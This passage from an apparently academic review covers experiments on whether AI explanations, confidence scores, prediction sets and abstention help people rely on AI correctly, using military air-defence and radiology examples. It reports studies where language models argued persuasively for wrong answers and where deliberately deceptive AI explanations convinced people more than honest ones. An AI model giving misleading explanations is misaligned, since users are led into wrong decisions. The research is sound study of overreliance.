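Civilian results may apply to similar military tasks. An analyst comparing two satellite photographs to find a damaged runway does much the same task as a factory worker comparing a product with a faultless one. An operator with four minutes to judge a radar track is in a different situation, which none of the experiments with soldiers reproduced. About half of the aircraft and strangers in these experiments were also hostile, whereas many threats are rare, and someone who expects one attacker in 50 tracks may react very differently to an alert.

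Real operators also work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could instruct its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who fires on a wrong label while following such instructions may have noticed the problem but had no authority to act on it. A better explanation would not help much unless the army's procedures also allowed the operator to stop.

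A direct test would be practical. Suppose explanations reduce the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 385 wrong recommendations in each of two groups, one with explanations and one without. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of tracks and each operator judges 100, each operator would see about five wrong recommendations. Each group would then need about 77 operators, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The Israeli experiments recruited more than ten times as many people as the two groups together would need.

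## Experiments in which explanations misled people

Most of the experiments so far tested whether explanations improve decisions. Others have tested whether an explanation can persuade people even when it is empty, wrong or irrelevant.

Explanations could mislead people in at least three ways. People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, an empty explanation should persuade them about as well as a real one. They may also find an argument for a wrong answer plausible. If so, an obvious contradiction should make the argument less convincing. Or they may face so much detail that they stop checking. If so, they should agree more when researchers add true facts that are irrelevant to the answer.

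### Explanations as a sign of competence

In the best-known test of an empty explanation, from the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When that person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none.

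*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

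| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood its processing and results | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The last row is the most striking because the placebos contained almost nothing to understand. But the groups were tiny, and a difference of 0 versus 4 salad choices would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The placebos also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. The experiment measured trust and compliance rather than mistakes, because the salad wasn't a wrong answer.

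The random highlights in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment were also a kind of placebo. That task had right answers, and the random highlights produced most of the accuracy gain that real highlights did. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with placebos, because a comparison with no explanation cannot show whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to having one.

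Poor explanations can also lead people to underrate a good system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) report an image-classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Participants could see how often the system was right, but they seem to have judged it partly by its explanations. This suggests that an explanation's quality matters as well as its presence, and that people could rely too little on an accurate classifier if its explanations look strange.

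A larger study suggests that the effect depends on experience. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the answers of 283 people who had predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text showing which facts had counted most towards the AI's suggestion.

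The text persuaded people new to AI whether or not the AI was right. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its suggestion 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. People with experience of AI who saw the text switched 51.1% of the time if the AI was right and 36.9% of the time if it was wrong.

This did not make the novices less accurate. The study's overall figures imply that the AI was right in about 64 of every 100 disagreements. In those 100 disagreements, novices would correct 49 of their own mistakes and abandon 26 right answers, for a net gain of 23. Experienced people would correct 33 and abandon 13, for a net gain of about 20. Anyone who switched every time would gain 28, so the text helped novices less than simply telling them to follow the AI would have.

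Many participants hardly read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in about 45% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. This is weaker evidence of careless reading than it seems, because the instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI's answer matched everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on.

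The novices' behaviour fits the idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, but does not prove that idea. Spillner and colleagues looked for patterns only after their original plan had failed, and the figures for novices come from a small part of the sample. The text explanations cited real facts about each student, so some novices may have read them carefully and found them plausible. Highlights conveyed the same kind of information but had no clear effect on switching, which suggests that the format mattered, although the people who saw highlights had also used a different, equally accurate AI from those who saw text.

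### Plausible arguments for wrong answers

A language model can argue for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such arguments. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. They showed the results to 308 people as the work of an AI called Theta.

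The experiment used yes-or-no and either-or questions whose answers few people know, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
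| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with answers given without explanations or sources more often when those answers were wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, and more confident when they did. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave a wrong answer with an explanation.

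Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not. This is the best evidence that plausibility matters, since an explanation was present in both cases. However, Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

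Sources reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, but this may be because more careful people clicked more often. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and a language model's links may not be. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

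*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged whether information was true. Deliberately false explanations persuaded them more than honest explanations did, and more than false labels without explanations. This may be because a false explanation can be made to sound right without having to fit the facts.

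A persuasive tone can backfire, though. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

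People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. With extremely persuasive ones, the increase tapered off and people took longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language made them suspicious. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that this was because explanations led people to follow more of the wrong predictions as well as more of the right ones, and the increase for wrong predictions was at least as large. A neutral explanation may therefore mislead people more than one written in obviously persuasive language.

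The newest result is more favourable. In an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. If both changes are real, explanations would improve accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time. But the increase in following right advice was not significantly different from the increase in following wrong advice, so the explanations may just have made people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong.

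### False trust in answers people cannot check

When people cannot check an answer, they have little to go on except the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve problems this hard. Each person judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

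The researchers measured false trust, which is the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. If *a* is again the share of answers that are right, and *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, then:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them would have a false trust of 50%. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would also have a false trust of 50% on average.

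Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, one also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw the answers with a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw the answers with arguments that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
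|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments for and against an answer showed the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. The possible objections may have given them reasons for doubt that they could not have found themselves.

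The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its figures only partly support this. False trust was highest with no explanation. Compared with the bare answer, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that difference is at least 14 points. The margin is also at least 14 points for the 7-point advantage of giving arguments for and against.

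The trace and the two-sided arguments also tied on overall accuracy, at 60.4%. Which one is better depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of its answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, people with the trace would judge about 72 of 100 answers correctly. People with the two-sided arguments would judge about 66 correctly, because they would reject more right answers. The two-sided arguments would then be preferable only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a decision to fire on an aircraft, but probably not of a homework problem.

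False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI got 90% of answers right and people behaved the same way, false trust would fall to about 7% with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. A low figure can therefore result from an accurate AI rather than people's good judgement, so comparing false trust between studies is risky.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided arguments, even though the model that wrote those arguments had seen only the question and R1's answer. They said yes 56.5% of the time for R1's own traces, whose faithfulness is also uncertain.

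When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. People may have found the traces for easier problems more helpful, so this comparison does not show that finding a trace helpful caused the mistakes. Still, the feeling of understanding was a bad guide to accuracy, as it was for the users of the diet app.

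### More detail than people can check

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. In one part of the study, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure". Depending on the model, a typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and a short one 24 to 34.

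People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often people gave a randomly picked right answer a higher estimate than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference probably due to chance.

The models' internal confidence, which people could not see, scored between 75% and 78%. It therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their usual explanations did not convey. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched this internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but the answers people gave to the questions themselves did not. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may express doubt better.

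The effect of length may have arisen because people stopped checking when there was too much to read, or because they took a long answer as a sign that the model knew the subject. The experiment cannot show which, since most participants knew too little about the questions to check even a short explanation.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested excess detail more directly in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. It used only race and gender, predicting that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data had passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

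In one experiment, 83 people each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Some also saw the model's accuracy. The fullest display added the exam results of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's grades and other details with everyone else's. The researchers call this extra material "trust junk". All of it was true, but it did not help people see how the model made its predictions.

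People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least information did. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions, and only three people came close. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

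People agreed with the model 69.5% of the time even when they knew almost nothing about it, so the explanations can account for only the 13-point rise to 82.6%, or about one candidate in eight. Even the 69.5% may not reflect trust in the model, because someone who ignored the prediction and judged only by the candidate's grades would often have reached the same conclusion. Since no group judged the candidates without the model, the experiment cannot show how much the prediction alone influenced people.

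The 13-point increase is still the strongest evidence here that irrelevant detail can persuade people, but the fullest display may have persuaded them for other reasons too. The charts could have looked like a sign of competence, and the results of similar candidates could have suggested a plausible reason for a prediction. To isolate the effect of quantity, researchers would need to vary the number of facts while keeping their apparent relevance the same.

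The experiment also does not show that a faithful explanation would have failed. Correll and colleagues left out feature importance scores because these would have revealed which features mattered. People saw each candidate's grades, law school and family income, and many assumed that the model used them. A much shorter display could have shown that it used only race and gender.

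## Confidence scores and other aids compared with explanations

Explanations leave the operator to judge whether the reasons are good enough. Other aids address reliability uncertainty more directly. The simplest is a confidence score, which estimates how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser that researchers described as extensively tested, but a test record, unlike a confidence score, can't vary from case to case.

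### Confidence scores against explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared confidence scores with explanations on a familiar task, predicting from census data whether someone had a high income. In each of 40 cases, people made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or switch to the AI's. Some screens showed how often the AI was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. Others showed a bar chart of Shapley values.

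People who saw the confidence score switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who saw the explanation, a bar chart, switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw only the prediction. The score therefore helped people choose when to rely on the AI, and the explanation did not. But only nine people saw the explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

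Neither aid made the final decisions more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When a low score led people to rely on their own judgement, they did no better than the AI, and when the score was high, they mostly agreed with it already. A confidence score is likely to help more when the operator has information the system lacks, such as a flight plan.

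A larger experiment did find a gain. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), a project of the US Army's research laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues gave 445 people an AI's predictions about incomes, loans and students' grades. Those who also saw the AI's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.049). Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy, and they took no longer to decide. In a second experiment, with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display used a needle or dots, or showed a single figure or a range.

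The researchers checked the uncertainty estimates against the correct answers before showing the estimates to anyone. That check is impossible while a case is undecided, so the small gain is closer to the most a confidence display could achieve on these tasks than to what an ordinary one would achieve.

People also respond to a confidence score that is unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight factual claims with an AI's help. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right half the time whether its stated certainty was high or low. People still used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Adding a written explanation to the score did not significantly change how often they used the verdict, but it did reduce checking. Of the people given an explanation, 55% to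 57% opened all the evidence behind the verdicts, compared with 83% of those without one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same experiment, reports that people's confidence in their own decisions also rose with the AI's stated certainty but not with explanations.

The best recent result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got 60% of the selected questions right. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its probability for each option were right 47.0% of the time. Those who saw its written reasoning were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone. They accepted more of its right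 answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 35.0% for people who saw probabilities.

The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference is large. Readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question, so the result fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations work. On visual puzzles, where a written argument is harder to check, the same researchers found no significant difference between probabilities, explanations and the answer alone. In a smaller study of 27 people, explanations of visual puzzles raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

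Confidence scores may also matter less when people answer questions than when they classify cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Scores that no longer fit the conditions

A confidence score helps only if it matches how often the system is right now, in the place where the operator is using it. Suppose the developers calibrated the radar classifier during a war, when 20% of aircraft were hostile, and the battery is still using it in peacetime, when 2% are. If hostile and harmless aircraft each look the same to the radar as before, the odds behind every score should change in proportion:

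$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80}$$

A score of 0.87 used to mean that the odds of a threat were 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. The odds are now about 0.55 to 1, which is a 35% chance, but the screen still shows 87%.

A programmer can correct for this with one line of code. A storm like the one described earlier is harder to correct for, because analysts would have to label new tracks to measure how far off the scores are. They would need many, since even 100 new tracks with scores near 0.87 would determine the true rate only to within about 7 percentage points. An interpretable model needs the same upkeep, because people can read its calculation without learning how often it is right.

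Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the harm caused by inaccurate confidence scores. They asked 126 people to recognise cities in photographs with help from an AI whose accuracy was fixed at 70%, but whose average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

| Average stated confidence | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
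|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were 10 points too high or too low, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit of using it. On a threat classifier, scores that are too high would lead to more attacks on harmless aircraft, and scores that are too low would lead operators to ignore real threats. Nearly three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI did not notice the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about it and gave them feedback. Most then noticed it, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, and their results did not improve.

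People can learn to correct a skewed confidence score with enough practice and feedback, but air-defence operators rarely get such feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people guessed from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, and found out after each of 50 attempts. With an overconfident AI, they went from 55% correct in the first ten attempts to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use them.

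Hedged wording cannot replace a good confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people accept less of an AI's advice without making them more accurate.

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set replaces the single label with a list of every label the system cannot rule out. The list is longer when its predictions are less certain. The usual method, conformal prediction, treats the model as a black box, using only its outputs. For example, a classifier might give each track a probability of being an airliner, a private plane, a drone or a strike aircraft, and its developers might want the true label to be on the list 90% of the time.

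1. They set aside 99 labelled tracks that they did not use in training.
2. For each track, they subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The result is high when the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new track, the system lists every label whose result is 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

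If the classifier gives a new track 0.50 for airliner, 0.30 for strike aircraft, 0.12 for drone and 0.08 for private plane, the set is "airliner or strike aircraft". If it gives a track 0.96 for airliner, the set contains only "airliner".

The method works because the new track's result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* labelled cases and an acceptable error rate *α*, the threshold is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and:

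$$P(\text{true label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The 90% guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, but a bad one will produce long lists. The new track must also come from the same mix as the 99 old ones. The guarantee no longer applies if a storm, a new type of aircraft or an enemy with a stolen transponder code changes that mix.

Even under stable conditions, the 90% is an average over all tracks. If only 2% of aircraft are hostile, a system that never listed "strike aircraft" could still list the correct label for 98% of aircraft while missing every attacker. Developers can prevent this by choosing a separate threshold for each label, but they then need enough examples of each. To guarantee that 95% of strike aircraft will have the correct label on their lists, they need at least 19 labelled strike aircraft. With fewer, the system has to put "strike aircraft" on every list.

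Even with 19 strike aircraft, the threshold would be the worst of the 19 results, and there is a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that all 19 come from the easiest 90% of strike aircraft. The system would then include the right label less than 90% of the time without anyone knowing. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee formally holds for any number of cases, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases.

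With enough data, prediction sets can include correct labels that a single answer would miss. A model in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) sorted patients' records into Parkinson's disease, related disorders and healthy people. When limited to a single answer, it correctly labelled only 10% of the patients with related disorders. Prediction sets from the same model included the correct label for 98% of them. The sets contained an average of 1.85 of the three possible labels, so they often left the doctor to choose between two.

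### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The tasks were recognising objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a prediction set. The sets and the lists of three included the right label about equally often, but the sets were shorter on average.

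People with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with lists of three on all three tasks. They were also clearly faster at classifying names, with no reliable difference in speed on the other tasks. On the comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. But the model alone would have been right about 67% of the time, so people would have done better to always accept its top answer. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

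This trial did not test the more common display, which is one label with a confidence score. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared that display with prediction sets. Its 600 participants chose among 1,000 possible labels for each picture. On easy pictures distorted with effects such as blur or snow, they were right 89.6% of the time with the top label and its confidence score, and 79.5% of the time with a prediction set. The result was different for hard distorted pictures.

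| What people saw | Hard pictures, sets of about 30 labels | Hard pictures, sets of about 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label with confidence | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten labels with confidence | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The top label was almost never right for these pictures, and it made people less accurate than they were alone. The sets avoided this because 90% of them still contained the right label. That was partly luck and partly selection, since the distortions had violated the assumption behind the guarantee. A different change in conditions could have left many sets without the right label. Searching through 91 labels is also a lot of work, and it brought no gain over working without AI.

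A threat classifier has far fewer labels, but an operator cannot tell from the set "airliner or strike aircraft" which is more likely, or by how much. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not settle how a person should best use such a set, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly to calculate expected harm. With the probabilities in the example, an operator can weigh a 30% chance that the track is a strike aircraft against a 58% chance that it is an airliner or a private plane with civilians on board.

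### Uncertain threat displays for soldiers

The US Army has tested a way to display uncertainty in aided target recognition, in which software marks possible targets in a soldier's headset. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure walk towards them and judged from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. A plain box surrounded the figure in all three rounds, and in two of them a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

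The researchers expected the displays to improve accuracy, but they found little evidence that the displays affected overall errors among the 29 soldiers they analysed. The displays may have changed the kind of mistake soldiers made. A wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friend, and when the camouflage was clear, soldiers with the plain box were cautious about calling a figure an enemy. For figures that started far away, about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, this caution disappeared, and the error rates were 33% and 37%.

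Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the AI when a target is hard to see. That would be reasonable if the AI identified distant targets better than the soldiers did, but its estimate was least accurate at that distance. With so few soldiers, the rise from 18% to 33% could also be due to chance. The plain box didn't indicate whether the figure was an enemy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of giving advice. A programming error made the response times for distant figures unusable, so it is unknown whether the estimate slowed those responses.

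The team's earlier study, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), compared a box, a soft glow and no marking for 40 soldiers and found little difference. None of the displays showed uncertainty. Together, the two studies suggest that haste greatly increases errors. In the later one, a points system and other changes cut the average response time from 15.7 seconds to 3.3. Errors on the clearest camouflage were about 7% in the earlier study and 27% in the later one, a much larger difference than any display produced.

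### Making people think first

Enforced reflection changes when people see an AI's advice but not what the advice contains. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people who were using an AI to help them choose ingredients for healthier meals. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only if they asked for it, and one made them wait for it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

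Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who like effortful thinking. Most of the sleep specialists in Kraft and colleagues' study also preferred to see the AI's suggestions from the start, so a hospital that let its staff choose would probably lose the benefit.

Reflection can also make people cling to a wrong answer. In Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles, the odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. Suppose that in wartime 80 of 100 alerts are right, and that reflection cuts the share of wrong alerts an operator follows from 60% to 40% and the share of right alerts from 90% to 85%. The operator then spares 4 more harmless aircraft but lets 4 more attackers through, so total accuracy stays at 80%.

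Deciding first also has a practical problem for an alarm system. An operator who sees only flagged tracks already knows what the classifier recommends. To judge independently, they would have to assess every track before seeing the classifier's label. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 tracks would take more than eight hours, mostly spent on airliners. Deciding first suits radiologists much better than air-defence crews, because radiologists have to look at every scan anyway.

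### Passing doubtful cases to a person

With abstention, the system gives no label when its uncertainty is too high and hands the case to a person. A prediction set can trigger this. If the only labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", a set that contains both shows only that the classifier couldn't rule out either one.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 tracks, and it abstains on the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, which include 40 of those 50. It then makes 10 mistakes on the other 900. If the operator judges 80 of the 100 doubtful tracks correctly, the total falls from 50 mistakes to 30. If the operator judges only 60 correctly, the total is still 50, because the classifier alone would also have got 60 right. Abstention helps only if people are more accurate than the system on the cases where its confidence is low. In the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people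 were not more accurate on those cases.

It also creates work, since checking the 100 doubtful tracks at four minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. If several arrive at once, as they might in an attack, some will not be checked in time, and the developers have to decide what the system does with those.

Direct tests with people are scarce. Using results from their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. Most of the gain came from preventing people from overruling the AI's correct answers. The rule corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people did (31.2% compared with 37.5%). People had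 also already seen the AI's answer, which a system that abstained would have withheld.

The results for the hard pictures in the table above suggest that withholding the model's top label can help. On the pictures that produced the longest sets, people were right 52.2% of the time when they saw no prediction and 40.9% when they saw the top label. In medicine, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a model misclassified a cancer sample, its prediction set still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. A set listing several cancer types could prompt a doctor to order another test, though the researchers did not try this with doctors.

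In the other 20.3% of those errors, the set left out the right answer, and nothing would have pointed the doctor towards it. Abstention has the same weakness in the radar example. If an attacker broadcasts an airliner's code, the system may confidently classify it as "not hostile". The system would then refer a hundred doubtful airliners to the operator but not the attacker.

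## Evidence from systems in use and from accidents

Participants in experiments rarely face real consequences, and most have used the system for less than an hour. Fieldwork and accident investigations record what people did while treating real patients or operating missile systems, often after years of practice. But nobody can rerun an accident with a different display, so this evidence can't show what an explanation would have changed. Accidents are also a skewed sample, because nobody investigates the thousands of alerts that operators handle correctly.

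### Three radiology departments

The closest observation of experts working with opaque AI comes from Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They began ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital in January 2019, studying 40 radiologists in three departments and taking notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses.

Each of the three departments had its own neural network. One marked possible nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans of the lungs, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. In published tests, all three had performed about as well as radiologists. None gave reasons for its results, and the doctors viewed those results only after forming their own opinion.

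In most cases, the AI's result differed from the doctor's first opinion, and the doctor became less certain. A lung specialist asked how the tool could know that one spot was a nodule and another was not. A breast specialist looked at a marked area, saw tissue just like the normal tissue nearby, and said, "I have no idea what it's thinking." Doctors felt more confident when the AI agreed with them.

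This supports the claim that an opaque system can add to an expert's doubt, but some of that doubt would have arisen anyway. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of cases, and the doctor will be right in nearly 99% of those. In the other 18%, the doctor will be right only half the time. A doctor who was 90% sure should drop to 50% after a disagreement, whether the second opinion comes from an opaque AI or a trusted colleague. Unlike the AI, a colleague could then answer questions. But no department had a tool that explained its results, so the study can't separate the effect of opacity from the effect of disagreement.

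The departments differed in what doctors did next.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Marks on a CT scan | Marks on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What doctors could re-examine | Many thin image slices, at different contrasts, and older scans | A few views of each breast, older mammograms and health records | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
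| Usual response to a conflicting result | Investigated it and often changed their diagnosis | Dismissed it after a brief look | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their answer |

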